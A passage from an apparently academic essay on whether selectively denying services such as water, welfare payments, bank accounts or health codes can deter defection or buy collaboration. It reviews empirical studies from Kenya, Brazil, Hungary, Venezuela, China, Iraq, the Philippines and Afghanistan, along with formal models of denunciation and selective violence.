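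So a small penalty changed behaviour even though people had outside options. The inequality suggests why. The company's billing system recorded every missed payment, so it could identify any landlord who didn't pay. Paying was also cheap, since the average water bill in one of the settlements was US$4.20 a month and the average landlord there earned US$551. But landlords had lacked a reason to believe that the company would act on its records.

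That belief may not have lasted. After a month, landlords who got notices had paid off 11.3 percentage points more of their debt than the comparison group, but by nine months the gap had narrowed to 7.8 points. Indebted neighbours in the same streets who got no notice paid no more than landlords elsewhere. Coville and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the notices as a one-time event.

The experiment also offers some evidence on resentment. Nine months later, landlords and tenants who had been through it thought the company about as fair as other people did, and the tenants were no more politically active than others. This mildly supports the idea that people forgive denial more easily than violence, but most of the disconnected compounds had their water back by then. Some critics thought the company should never have run the experiment. Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya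 raises questions about ethics* quotes the political scientist Raul Pacheco-Vega, who objected that the experiment's purpose was to find out whether there would be a political backlash, not to improve people's lives.

A disconnection wasn't strictly selective, because the landlord owed the money but his tenants lost their water too. Landlords who lived elsewhere seem to have responded about as much as those who lived in the compound. This suggests that withholding a service can pressure someone who doesn't use it, as long as he depends on people who do.

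Brazil's government threatens families with a much larger loss and repeats the threat every month. Bolsa Família, a programme that reaches about 14 million poor families, pays a stipend only if every child aged 6 to 15 attends at least 85 percent of school days. Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2018) calculate in *Learning Spillovers in Conditional Welfare Programs* that a family with three children at the threshold of extreme poverty would receive about 40 percent of its income from the programme. If one child misses too much school, the whole family's payment is at risk.

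The penalties increase in five steps. The first time a family fails to comply, it gets a warning and loses no money. The second time, the government withholds the payment for 30 days, then pays it. For the third and fourth failures, the family permanently loses 60 days' benefits each time. After the fifth, the family is removed from the programme and normally has to wait 18 months to reapply. A family that complies for 18 months in a row has its record cleared.

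*Learning about the Enforcement of Conditional Welfare Programs*, by La Ferrara, Kaufmann and Brollo, shows that attendance rises after the government penalizes a family. Families learn about a penalty when they collect their money, on a day set by the last digit of a parent's social security number. Because that digit is essentially random, the researchers could separate the effect of the notice from other reasons attendance might change.

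Families also respond to warnings given to others. Brollo and colleagues found that when the share of a child's classmates with a warning rises by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the child becomes 1.2 percent less likely to break the attendance rule in the next month and 2.4 percent less likely in the month after. For neighbours who collect their money on the same day, the figures are 1.5 and 3 percent. The effect also appears when the warned children are classmates of the child's brother or sister, even in a different school, so it isn't just the result of something that happened in one classroom.

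These effects are small, but families respond more when the people around them have reached a harsher penalty than their own family has. When they see someone else lose two months' money, they learn that the government does carry out that penalty, whereas they learn little from another first warning. In the inequality, the penalty stays the same while their estimate of p goes up.

To deter defection by denying services, an actor would therefore have to let people see the penalties. It would probably also have to keep imposing them, which may be why neighbours responded in Brazil but not in Nairobi.

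### Penalties for political choices

Few people object on principle to paying for water or sending their children to school. Making them act against their political views is harder, and the evidence that denying services can do it is weaker.

In rural Hungary, many poor families depend on public works jobs that the local mayor hands out. The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young surveyed 1,860 people in 93 rural communities after the April 2014 parliamentary election, which Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won, to find out how many had faced threats over their vote. Because people might be afraid to say so, the survey let them keep their answers private. Half the respondents heard a list of harmless statements about the election, and the other half heard the same list plus a statement that they had worried about a relative losing a public works job if they "voted wrong". Everyone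 reported only how many statements were true. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who had this worry.

Mares and Young used the same method for threats by moneylenders, gifts in return for votes, and favours from the mayor's staff. Each of the four estimates was between 5 and 7 percent of respondents.

The threats went disproportionately to people who already felt close to a party. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with a 4.4-point increase in the chance of feeling pressure over public works and a 6.3-point increase for pressure from moneylenders. Mares and Young explain this by the secret ballot. About 96 percent of the voters surveyed believed nobody could see how they had voted, but local party agents could still see who turned up, so it made sense for the agents to push reliable supporters to the polls. These supporters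 had also been first in line for the jobs, so they had something to lose.

Denial is hard to use against opponents because a mayor can only take away what someone already has, and mayors prefer to give jobs to their friends. A government might have to spend years providing services to people it distrusts before it could threaten to withdraw them. Banks and phone companies have an advantage because they usually serve everyone.

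Mares and Young measured who faced threats, but not whether the threats changed anyone's vote. They argue that threats should be more effective than gifts of the same value, because experiments in psychology show that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

Hungary's April 2026 election is a more recent test of dependence. Fidesz lost power after 16 years, on a record turnout of 77.8 percent. But *The Dependence Paradox* (Messing and Durst 2026) shows that across the country's 3,155 settlements, the party generally did better where more people had little schooling. Messing and Durst attribute this partly to poor villagers' reliance on mayors and faith-based organisations for work, food, medicine and credit. People feared losing these patrons if the government changed.

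The new governing party, Tisza, did win in some places with many poorly educated voters. Messing and Durst, who did fieldwork in one northern county, report that these were typically places where independent activists had stayed active or where local business owners could act without the mayor. Having somebody else to turn to seems to have mattered, as it did for the Mexican towns that abandoned the PRI. But state television had also told villagers that Tisza would send young Hungarians to the front in Ukraine, and a comparison of settlements can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the fear of losing a job. Any votes the old government gained from dependence in these villages weren't enough to keep it in power.

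Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, about 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. Unlike votes, the signatures were not secret, and Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, published the signers' names on his website. After Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004, a computer program called Maisanta spread through government offices. Officials could enter anyone's identity card number to see whether that person had signed the third petition. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities used these lists to keep opponents out of some government jobs and services.

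*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) matched the petition data to national household surveys. After the list came out, identified opponents' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. In the 2009 working paper, Hsieh and colleagues show that signers' wages had kept pace with everyone else's until 2004, and that non-signers in the same kinds of jobs saw no similar drop. People who had signed the third petition lost about 9 percent, while those who had signed only the earlier petitions, and whose signatures therefore didn't appear in Maisanta, had no measurable loss. Signers also became less likely to work for the government and more likely to have informal jobs, which usually pay less.

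This is unusually good evidence that a government can impose selective denial on millions of people, but it shows how large the penalty was, not whether it deterred anyone. Hsieh and colleagues include a simple model in which a person signs if his dislike of Chávez is greater than the punishment he expects, allowing for the chance that Chávez loses and can't punish him. They use the model to interpret the fall in earnings and do not estimate how many people the penalty kept from signing.

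The petition drives give some hints about deterrence. Before the third petition, Chávez said on national television that the names of people who signed against him would go on record, and a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Nearly 3.5 million people signed anyway, up from 2.8 million for the second petition. When the electoral council questioned 1.2 million of the signatures, more than half of those voters signed again.

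On the other hand, about 1.4 million people who had signed one of the first two petitions did not sign the third. Some may have been afraid. Others may have had trouble getting to an official signing station in the four days the stations were open, or may have changed their minds. The threats didn't stop the petition, but we can't tell how well they worked without knowing how many people would have signed if there had been no threats.

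Signers also had reason to discount Chávez's threat, because they were trying to remove him from office. The more people they expected to sign, the more likely it must have seemed that he would be gone before he could punish them. Mexican towns were in a similar position, but no town wanted to go first, whereas a petition lets people act together. This weakness isn't specific to denial, since a government that threatens violence also has to stay in power to carry it out, but it gives an unpopular provider of services good reason to worry about open elections.

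In *How Clientelism Works* (2024), Francisco Rodríguez, who had worked on the earlier Maisanta study, examined how benefits could help Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. In November 2021, preliminary results put an opposition candidate ahead in the election for governor of Barinas, Chávez's home state. The Supreme Court stopped the count and ordered a new election for January 9, 2022. Hardly anyone had expected a second election, so Rodríguez could compare Barinas with the neighbouring state of Apure, which didn't have one.

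The benefit was a package of subsidised food, which local committees sold cheaply to families. Most committee members came from organisations that supported the government. Each distributor dealt with no more than 15 families and could get to know them well. One resident of Caracas said some neighbours had stopped getting packages after opposition legislators visited them.

Rodríguez surveyed about 2,500 heads of household in the two states. After he controlled for lasting differences between households, the odds of getting at least one package during the second campaign were nearly four times as high in Barinas as in Apure. The increase was largest for people who had voted for a third party in November, who received about 26 percent more packages than government voters. The government seems to have used an access privilege, instead of a threat, to try to win over voters it thought it could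 still persuade.

The government gained little support from the food it distributed. Each additional package was associated with a 9 to 33 percent increase in the odds that someone who had voted against the government would switch to voting for it. Only one of the three estimates is statistically significant, and the effect is not significant when Rodríguez compares people within the same municipality. People also reported their own votes, and some may have adjusted their answers in case the government heard them. The opposition won the second election by 14 points.

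The stakes were low and the monitoring was weak. The food packages made up about 7 percent of an average household's food consumption, so losing them would have hurt but wouldn't have left most families hungry. Distributors could see who went to rallies but probably not how anyone voted. Soldiers escorted the delivery trucks, but they couldn't see how people voted either. A family could therefore take the food and vote for the opposition with little risk.

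### From paying a bill to informing

Much of what an armed group wants from civilians is compliance, such as paying taxes, registering with the authorities or staying off the rival's phone network. The evidence is more relevant to these acts than to informing on a guerrilla, which is very different from paying a bill. The results from Nairobi and Brazil suggest that even a modest penalty can work when the act takes little money or effort, the provider can see whether people have done it, and no one will kill them for it. This is an inference, since neither study took place in a war.

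Political conviction makes the penalty less effective. Millions of people signed the third petition in Venezuela, even though signing was about as visible as missing a water bill and the government had made its threats in public. Many of them evidently cared more about removing Chávez than about the expected penalty. Committed rebels presumably care at least as much about their cause, so a provider that can take away only a few percent of their income is unlikely to deter them. It might do better with people who help the rebels for money or convenience.

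We can learn almost nothing from the experiments about how people respond when a rival punishes cooperation with death, because nobody threatened to kill a Kenyan landlord for paying the water company or a Brazilian mother for sending her son to school. The largest loss in any of these studies was a transfer worth about 40 percent of a very poor family's income, and no one has shown that the threat of losing that much would persuade someone to risk being killed.

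People under pressure also tend to do the minimum. Landlords in Nairobi could keep their water by paying part of what they owed, and some got it back just by agreeing to a payment plan. A villager who wants his account back might similarly name someone he dislikes, or a rebel who has already left. The water company could count the money it received, but a bank that restores accounts in return for names could not quickly tell whether the names were useful.

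## Knowing whom to cut off

A water company's accounts show which customers haven't paid, but a bank's accounts don't show who told the rebels about an army convoy or let two rebels sleep in his barn. An actor that punishes defectors by cutting off services therefore needs either neighbours who will inform on them or records good enough to identify them without informants.

### Why neighbours talk or keep quiet

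Kalyvas found many motives for denunciation. A member of a rebel committee in a Greek village told him about a young man who had denounced the brother of a girl he loved, because the brother had interfered. Since most villages have grudges like this, Kalyvas concludes that people hold back mainly because they fear retaliation. The victim's family can denounce the denouncer to the other side.

His model has two villagers, A and B, who support opposite sides. If A denounces B, A's side manages to kill B with probability p. A values B's death at x. B's family may then denounce A to B's side, which kills A, and A counts this as a loss of y. If the chance of this retaliation is q, A's expected payoff from denouncing B is

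p(x − qy)

So A denounces B when x is greater than qy. Kalyvas sets x = 33 and y = 100, so A denounces B only if q is below 0.33. The more control A's side has, the lower q is, because the other side can't reach A. Where the two sides are about equally strong, q is too high for both villagers, and neither denounces the other.

Kalyvas had killings in mind, but we can extend the model to a bank that only freezes B's account. Suppose A values the freeze at 5 and the rebels still kill informers. Then A will inform only if q is below 0.05. He runs the same risk for a much smaller gain, so he has to feel much safer to help a bank than to help an army. He would probably feel that safe only where one side has almost complete control. The silence that Kalyvas expects in evenly contested places would then spread to places where one side is clearly ahead. The 5 is an assumption, but the threshold falls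 whenever an informer gains less from a freeze than from a killing.

A bank doesn't have to catch B, so p is close to 1. But in this model p multiplies both x and qy, so raising it cannot make A want to make a denunciation he would otherwise avoid. The bank could instead pay A, or offer him a permit or some other privilege. A payment worth 28 would bring the threshold back to 0.33, but it would also attract people who have no true information to sell.

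The model leaves out conscience, which may make people more willing to inform when the target will lose services rather than his life. In June 1944, the Germans arrested several men in Ermioni, a small town in the Argolid, and accused them of belonging to the resistance. An assembly of eighty townspeople met to decide whether fifteen local men should go to the Germans, and voted in secret to have more than half of them deported. The result surprised everyone, so a smaller committee went to the nearby town of Kranidi for advice. People there had just discovered that the Germans had shot six men handed over in the same way, and they advised freeing everyone, which Ermioni did. This suggests that some people will hand over a neighbour as long as they don't expect him to die, although it is only one town and deportation is far worse than losing a bank account.

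A freeze might also change the risk of retaliation, though it's hard to say in which direction. B's family may be less likely to want an informer killed over a frozen bank account than over B's death. But B is still alive to work out who informed on him, and the rebels may hunt for informers even if no one complains.

A bank can at least make informing more discreet. In one Greek village, so many people recognised the hooded informer who came with the Germans that he had to take his hood off. A tip sent by phone would be harder to trace, although people in a small place can often guess who sent it, particularly if the informer's family was already feuding with the accused person's. Anonymity also makes lying safer. An American officer in Iraq complained that only one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. In Cartagena del Chairá, Colombia, the authorities arrested 74 people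 in 2003 on the word of one man, and many locals thought he had acted out of malice.

Armed groups can check one denunciation against others and punish people who lie, but Kalyvas found few civil wars in which they did this well, because it takes firm control and an efficient bureaucracy. A bank might do better, because if an informer says that a shopkeeper has been paying the rebels, it can check the shopkeeper's transfers, unless he paid in cash.

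### Records instead of informers

Drawing on the studies of Barrancabermeja and other places, Kalyvas suggested that a side with overwhelming resources doesn't have to wait for denunciations, because it can interrogate civilians and enemy defectors or threaten a whole community with punishment. Interrogation is difficult without soldiers. An unarmed provider could threaten to cut off a whole district, but informers would still have to fear the rebels.

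Digital surveillance looks more promising because nobody has to be in the village to do it. It can detect a money transfer to a known rebel, and it might detect a phone that repeatedly appears where a rebel unit camps, but it can't detect a meal given to rebels or a warning spoken in person. Families also share phones and accounts, so a record may identify a household without showing which member helped the rebels.

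The main wartime evidence comes from Syria. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, asked whether the government killed differently depending on how much internet access it allowed. She sorted records of killings into targeted and untargeted using supervised text classification, in which a program learns from records that people have labeled by hand. She then compared the killings with internet accessibility in different parts of the country, the first such analysis below the national level.

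Targeted killings increased with internet accessibility, while areas with little access suffered more indiscriminate campaigns. Gohdes attributes this to the information people give away online about themselves and others, which helps a government choose its victims, particularly in areas it does not fully control. Shutting down the internet makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government then knows less about whom to target. The Hertie School, where Gohdes is a professor, quotes her as suggesting that such controls could open up zones that had been hard to reach through conventional intelligence.

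If a government can pick out individuals in places it doesn't fully control, a bank or phone company might be able to as well. But calling a killing "targeted" describes how the killers chose the victim, and they may have chosen the wrong person. The finding is also a correlation, and places with internet access may have differed from the others in ways that affected the killing.

Gohdes's argument also implies a problem for anyone who wants to punish people by cutting them off. While a man uses his phone and bank card, the companies can see whom he calls and pays. Once they block him, he borrows a phone and uses cash, and they learn much less. A provider that needs its records to find defectors would have to cut people off rarely, or only from services from which it learns little.

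In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, which uses evidence from peacetime China, Xu (2020) starts from the problem that a dictator cannot tell radical opponents from moderates with milder complaints. Both have reason to hide what they think, so the dictator pays for welfare and public services for everyone. This spending won't win over the radicals, but it may keep the moderates from joining them. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, the dictator can repress them directly and spend less on everyone else.

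Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage linked databases of residents to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added tools for monitoring the internet. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and some 280 others finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in counties in the early and late prefectures. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the early group, depending on the statistical method, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly.

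In these counties, the shortfall in welfare and other services was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so moving money from welfare to the police could not account for all of it. Xu therefore doubts that a tight budget explains the shortfall.

The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and urban districts. Xu counted political prisoners using a database of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. The cameras added about 0.1 detentions per county per year to an average of 0.13, nearly doubling it. By 2017, the difference between pilot counties and the others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, but can't tell from the data which is true. If people learned to hide, a bank that relies on its records should expect its customers to do the same.

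When a person on the police blacklist for petitioning the authorities bought a train ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The railway could instead have refused to sell the ticket, which would have been selective denial.

Xu thinks rulers have good reason to prefer jailing radicals to buying them off. Buying off a radical can cost much more, and neither side can trust the other, since the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed and the radical may take the money and protest anyway. A service that the ruler can withdraw at any moment discourages the radical from cheating better than a one-off payment would. But it also makes the ruler harder to trust, because the radical knows that cooperating today doesn't guarantee access tomorrow.

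In both Syria and China, better information went together with more precise use of force. The two studies show that governments able to use both denial and force don't necessarily give up force when they learn more. This isn't strong evidence that information can't support denial by itself, because both governments already had soldiers, police and prisons, and neither study covers an actor with good information but no means of force. Xu also cites Venezuela's Maisanta list, but the people on it had identified themselves by signing.

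Even China's surveillance relies on many people. In China Leadership Monitor, Minxin Pei estimates that informants of the most general kind make up between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting the specialised ones whom the police recruit. He argues that the system depends mainly on labour and organisation because the technology has many blind spots. Local officials and informants, for example, still have to check where people on the watch lists are. If a state that has no armed rival and runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems needs about ten million informants, a bank in a war zone would probably need some too.

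### How accurate the cutoffs have to be

Whoever supplies the names, some of them will be wrong. Zhukov (2026), in *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, models how selective a side's punishment has to be before civilians respond by cooperating with it. Each civilian divides his cooperation between two armed sides. Some people mainly risk being singled out as collaborators, while others mainly risk being hit by accident, perhaps because they live near a target. Zhukov expresses this as a number θ, which is close to 0 for the first group and close to 1 for the second. Selectivity, λ, also runs from 0 to 1. If one side punishes and the other holds back, the share of a person's cooperation that goes to the punishing side is

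1/2 + ρ(λ − θ)/γ

ρ is the severity of the punishment and γ measures how much people want to stay neutral. If ρ = 1, γ = 2 and λ = 0.7, someone with θ = 0.5 gives the punishing side 60 percent of his cooperation, up from 50. Someone with θ = 0.8 gives it only 45 percent, because obeying does little to protect him. Zhukov calls the first response submission and the second defiance.

Zhukov had violence in mind, but the formula suggests how denial would compare. Severity multiplies the effect, so a milder punishment gains less support when the aim is good and loses less when it is bad. A freeze with ρ = 0.1 would move the first person to 51 percent and the second to 49.5. A freeze may also take very few resources to impose, and in the model a side that needs fewer resources to punish can benefit from doing so at a somewhat lower λ. But λ still has to be higher than the average θ. Below that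 level, punishment drives people away however few resources it takes, and it makes sense only for a side that doesn't need their help, for example because it has foreign troops or oil money.

Zhukov tested the model on 136 samples of conflict data from 50 countries. The outcome was the government's advantage, meaning whether it could keep attacking while the rebels held back, compared with the reverse. More selective government targeting was associated with a greater advantage in 101 samples, and the association was statistically significant in 53 of those. No sample had a significant association in the opposite direction.

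Soviet secret police records show the same pattern in western Ukraine, where Soviet forces fought nationalist insurgents between 1944 and 1950. On Zhukov's scale, the Soviet advantage was 0.14 in the districts where Soviet violence was least selective and 0.25 where it was most selective. In the least selective districts, more than 93 percent of Soviet violence fell on civilians, yet the Soviets were still able to keep attacking. Zhukov attributes this to resources that made them less dependent on local people.

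These results fit the idea that selective punishment produces compliance, but they don't measure compliance directly. Zhukov measures selectivity as the share of a side's attacks aimed at armed opponents instead of civilians. Shooting a guerrilla counts as selective, presumably even if it drives his neighbours to join the rebels. The measure doesn't show whether the civilians a government punished had really helped the rebels, and a bank's most likely mistake would be cutting off civilians who hadn't. Zhukov also notes that better-trained units may both aim more carefully and sustain attacks for longer.

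A made-up example shows how common such mistakes could be. In a district of 10,000 adults, 100 secretly help the rebels. The bank's records correctly flag 90 of them, but also flag 5 percent of everyone else, or 495 people. About 85 percent of the frozen accounts then belong to people who did nothing. The threat could still work, because helping the rebels carries a 90 percent chance of losing one's account, compared with 5 percent for staying loyal. Deterrence depends on the gap between those two risks, and the share of innocent people among the victims can be a poor guide to that gap. The 495 still have a grievance, and they outnumber the helpers about five to one.

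### Whether it is enough to look accurate

Kalyvas goes further and argues that people only need to believe that a side is choosing its victims for what they did. His best example is the IRA, which fought British rule in Ireland. The historian Peter Hart found that very few of the people it killed as informers between 1916 and 1923 had actually informed. In 1921, British intelligence concluded that only one of the victims had given it information, but it still judged the IRA's war on informers highly effective.

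According to Kalyvas, three things sustain this belief. People know or suspect that the group has agents in the village, so they assume it has reasons for what it does. The agents also keep it from making obvious mistakes. And because people help the enemy in secret, nobody can be sure that a dead man was innocent. One Algerian remembered hearing of murders by the FLN, the independence movement, and concluding that the victims must have been traitors. The families knew they were not, but were often too frightened to say so.

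A bank would find this belief harder to maintain. The owner of a frozen account is alive to protest, and if the bank has no gunmen, he may have little to fear from doing so. He can show others his statements. If the bank unfreezes the account, it also shows his neighbours that it makes mistakes. But people who don't understand how a bank finds suspects may think it knows more than it does. Kalyvas remarks that the ideal strategy for an armed group would be to pick victims at random while appearing to select them, though the pretence would be too hard to keep up. It might be easy for a bank, at least until the victims compared their cases.

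Banks also have a reason to block too many people. If the law punishes a bank for serving someone on a blacklist but not for turning away someone who isn't on it, the safe course is to freeze any account that looks doubtful. This is inferred from the incentives, not measured. Armed groups often think the same way. Kalyvas quotes a slogan popular among some Vietnamese insurgents that it was better to kill by mistake than to release by mistake.

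Russia may soon write this preference into law. Its banks already have to freeze, within 24 hours, the accounts of anyone on the government's list of terrorists and extremists. The list has more than 15,000 names, including the novelist Boris Akunin and Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram. Meduza's *Russia's financial watchdog proposes freezing bank accounts over partial matches* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency that keeps the list proposed that banks should also halt transactions by customers whose details only partly match a listed person's. The halt would last five business days unless the authorities extended it, and the agency would decide what counts as a match.

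The purpose is to catch people who slip through under another version of their name, and more than 800 people on the list have several recorded versions of their details. But if each person on the list partly matched ten other bank customers, 150,000 people who aren't on it could lose access to their money for a week. Unlike the IRA's victims, most of them could show fairly easily that the bank had the wrong person. Nobody can avoid this kind of freeze by behaving differently, and if it happens to enough people, others will stop seeing a frozen account as evidence that its owner did something. The five-day limit makes each mistake less serious, but people will notice it just as easily.

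Officials in the Chinese province of Henan had the opposite problem in 2022, because everyone could see whom they had chosen. Several small rural banks there had stopped withdrawals in April, and customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Everyone in China then carried a health code on their phone, which was supposed to turn red if they might have Covid. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) describes depositors whose green codes turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station, so that they could no longer move about freely.

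The officials didn't need informers for this, since the victims had identified themselves by opening an account. They gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, but only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site. Officials could therefore use the list to identify people who had lost money much more reliably than people who had come to protest. By the definitions used here, many of the red codes were closer to punishing a group than to selective denial.

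The pretext made things worse. The codes could deter protest only if depositors understood that travelling to Zhengzhou would get them into trouble, but officials couldn't tell them this because a red code was supposed to mean a risk of infection. The depositors worked it out and complained publicly. The party's disciplinary authorities punished five officials, two of whom had made the decision without authorisation. According to Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'*, the city's epidemic office had asked a data firm to change the codes. People believed that somebody was selecting the victims, as Kalyvas's theory requires. But they already knew that the depositors had asked for their own money, so they blamed the officials.

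It is unclear how many depositors stayed at home because of the codes, and staying at home would have been compliance rather than collaboration. In July, some depositors' codes turned red again. The authorities blamed a change of computer systems, and some of the codes soon went back to green. The explanation may have been true, but after June the depositors had little reason to believe it.

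## Protecting cooperators from a rival that kills

The depositors in Henan could give up and go home because no rival group would kill them for obeying the officials. In a civil war, soldiers who hold a village can protect cooperators as well as punish defectors, but a bank cannot protect them. The closest evidence on whether services can still win people's help comes from aid in war zones, where governments have offered roads, clinics and jobs while insurgents tried to stop them.

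### Buying information in Iraq

The main theory of how services produce collaboration comes from *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011). Somebody usually sees an insurgent plant a roadside bomb, and the government has enough soldiers to stop any attack it knows about, so it needs witnesses to share what they know. To persuade them, the government can offer services that a community will enjoy only if the government ends up in control. By contrast, a road that the rebels would leave in place gives nobody a reason to inform on them.

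Let g be the value of the services, v the harm that the rebels' attacks do to the community, and n the community's dislike of being under the government. The community informs if

n < g + v

The rebels can make this less likely by retaliating against communities that inform (r) or by providing services of their own (s). The condition then becomes

n < g + v − r − s

Suppose n is 4, g is 3 and v is 2. The community informs, because 4 is less than 3 + 2. If the rebels can retaliate with r = 2, the community keeps quiet unless the government raises g above 4. Better services can therefore make up for some retaliation, but they also make retaliation more likely by leading more communities to inform.

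That is less encouraging for a bank than it sounds, because the model assumes that informers are anonymous. The rebels can tell that somebody in the village talked, but not who, so they can only punish the village as a whole. The model also assumes that services have no effect without armed effort. The government's chance of controlling the area is h(m)i, where i is the information it gets and m is its armed effort, and h(m) is zero when m is zero. A government with no forces never gains control, so the village never receives the promised services and has no reason to talk.

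Berman and his co-authors also consider what happens if rebel attacks hurt civilians as badly under government control as under rebel control. Informing then no longer makes anyone safer. They conclude that in this extreme case the government can't reduce the violence with either services or force. They think this explains why military doctrine puts so much weight on protecting the population.

They tested the theory on a programme that let American commanders in Iraq pay for small local projects. They matched about $3 billion of spending to 168,730 attacks in 104 districts between 2004 and 2008. Spending and attacks rose together overall because commanders spent more in violent districts, but the relationship reversed for changes within each district. From 2007 on, each extra dollar per resident went with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over six months, compared with an average of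 58.6. The reduction per dollar was several times larger for projects costing $50,000 or less than for larger ones. The rest of the reconstruction money, about 90 percent of the total, had no such effect.

Between 2004 and 2006, even the commanders' projects made no measurable difference. The researchers think the projects began to work in 2007 because American troops moved out of large bases into small outposts, where they learned what people needed. But having soldiers nearby also made it safer for people to talk to them, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The researchers counted attacks rather than tips, so we have to infer that people gave information in return for services.

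A follow-up paper, *Modest, Secure, and Informed* (Berman, Felter and colleagues, 2013), added the number of combat battalions in each district to the analysis. With each additional battalion, a dollar per resident spent on small projects reduced violence by a further 1.2 attacks per 100,000 people. In districts with no battalion, the effect of small projects was not distinguishable from zero.

The results for a civilian programme of job training and small building projects were even less favourable to unarmed provision. Where there was no battalion, an extra dollar of spending per resident was associated with about three more attacks per 100,000 people, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Each battalion reduced that figure by almost three, so the programme was associated with a clear drop in attacks only in districts with at least two battalions. This is about the best evidence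 in the Iraqi data on what services do without soldiers, but it is limited because a district without a battalion could still have police or soldiers from the next district. The pattern is also weaker when the researchers measure troops per resident instead of the number of battalions.

### When insurgents attack the aid

Commanders in Iraq chose where to spend, which leaves some doubt about cause and effect. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) makes a cleaner comparison. It studies the Philippines' largest anti-poverty programme, which ran from 2003 to 2008 with a budget of $180 million from the World Bank. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province could join, so the paper compares those just poor enough to qualify with those that narrowly missed out. A typical grant was about $150,000, or 15 percent of a municipality's annual budget, and villagers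 proposed what to build with it.

Municipalities that barely qualified for the programme suffered a large increase in casualties. Most of the additional casualties came from attacks that insurgents started, and most of the victims were government soldiers or police. Much of the violence came in the six months before the programme began, while officials were still explaining it to residents. Violence seems to have risen even in some places that never took part. Programme managers told the researchers that some insurgent groups had used violence to frighten people out of joining.

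There was no money to steal in the first six months, even if the insurgents wanted it. In the published version of their study, Crost, Johnston and Felter (2014) conclude that the results are consistent with insurgents trying to sabotage the programme because they feared its success would weaken their position. If so, a rival may start shooting before a service has won people over.

Aid seems to help a side that has already shut its rival out of an area, but it can make things worse where the rival is still present. In *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency*, Renard Sexton compared detailed records of violence in Afghanistan with American counterinsurgency aid, some of which varied at random for administrative reasons. Aid reduced violence in districts that coalition forces controlled and increased it in contested ones. Sexton explains in Roll Call's *Did U.S. Aid 'Win Hearts and Minds' in Afghanistan?*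 (2017) that insurgents responded to the aid by attacking civilians as well as troops.

It also matters whether the rival needs the villagers' support. In the interior of Afghanistan, most Taliban fighters were local men who depended on their neighbours for food, shelter and intelligence. People there became less willing to support the insurgents when development improved their lives. Near the eastern border, many fighters came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan. Fotini Christia, quoted by the American Economic Association, concludes that aid is not a useful tool against that kind of insurgency. A service provider would presumably have the same trouble with any rival that doesn't depend on local support.

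The wider literature is not very encouraging. *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (Zürcher, 2017) reviewed 19 studies, 14 of them within-country studies of Afghanistan, Iraq, Colombia, the Philippines or India. According to a later article, *Losing Hearts & Minds*, the review shows that aid in conflict zones is more likely to worsen violence than to reduce it. The same article reports that the American commanders' programme made little difference in Afghanistan, despite its apparent success in Iraq. We shouldn't rely too heavily on the review, though, because 3ie, which appraises evidence on development, gives its findings a confidence level of "low".

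Recent work hasn't settled the matter. Bitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Aid and Local Conflict Dynamics in Africa*, still describe the evidence as mixed and note that studies of different countries and periods are rarely comparable. In a doctoral thesis, Poulter (2026) found evidence against the idea that aid wins hearts and minds in Afghanistan, and called the finding surprising because soldiers and academics had so widely accepted the idea.

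### What carries over to denial

All of these studies are about giving people things, and none examines a government taking a service away from one person because of what he did. The closest evidence in them is a 2010 survey in Afghanistan, which Berman and colleagues cite in their first study. Of 210 officers and officials who could approve the commanders' projects, 61 percent said they would halt one if local people began to support the insurgents more. That threat of denial would fall on the whole community, including anyone who had been passing on tips.

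Insurgents who attack an aid programme because it might win people over probably have the same motive to attack people who give in when a bank threatens to freeze their accounts. Freezing accounts doesn't require building sites that insurgents could ambush or road crews they could kidnap. They might attack the bank's branches, but killing a customer who had cooperated would often be easier.

Selective denial may also make those customers easier to find, because an account that suddenly works again could reveal that its owner cooperated. Berman and his co-authors argue that governments have reason to provide public services instead of simply paying informers, because a private reward undermines the informer's anonymity. Everyone in a district can use a new clinic, so visiting it doesn't identify anyone as an informer.

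Suppose a bank freezes 100 accounts in a village and restores those of the ten people who inform. The rebels can then identify the informers by their restored accounts. The bank could hide the informers by also restoring 40 other accounts at random, so that only one restored account in five belongs to an informer. But then a man who says nothing has a 44 percent chance of getting his account back, so he has much less reason to inform. The 40 others are also in danger if the rebels decide to kill everyone whose account was restored.

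An army that pays informers in cash has a similar problem, but it can at least station soldiers near them. The bank has to choose between a reward that people will notice and a weaker incentive.

### The killing of suspected collaborators in the first intifada

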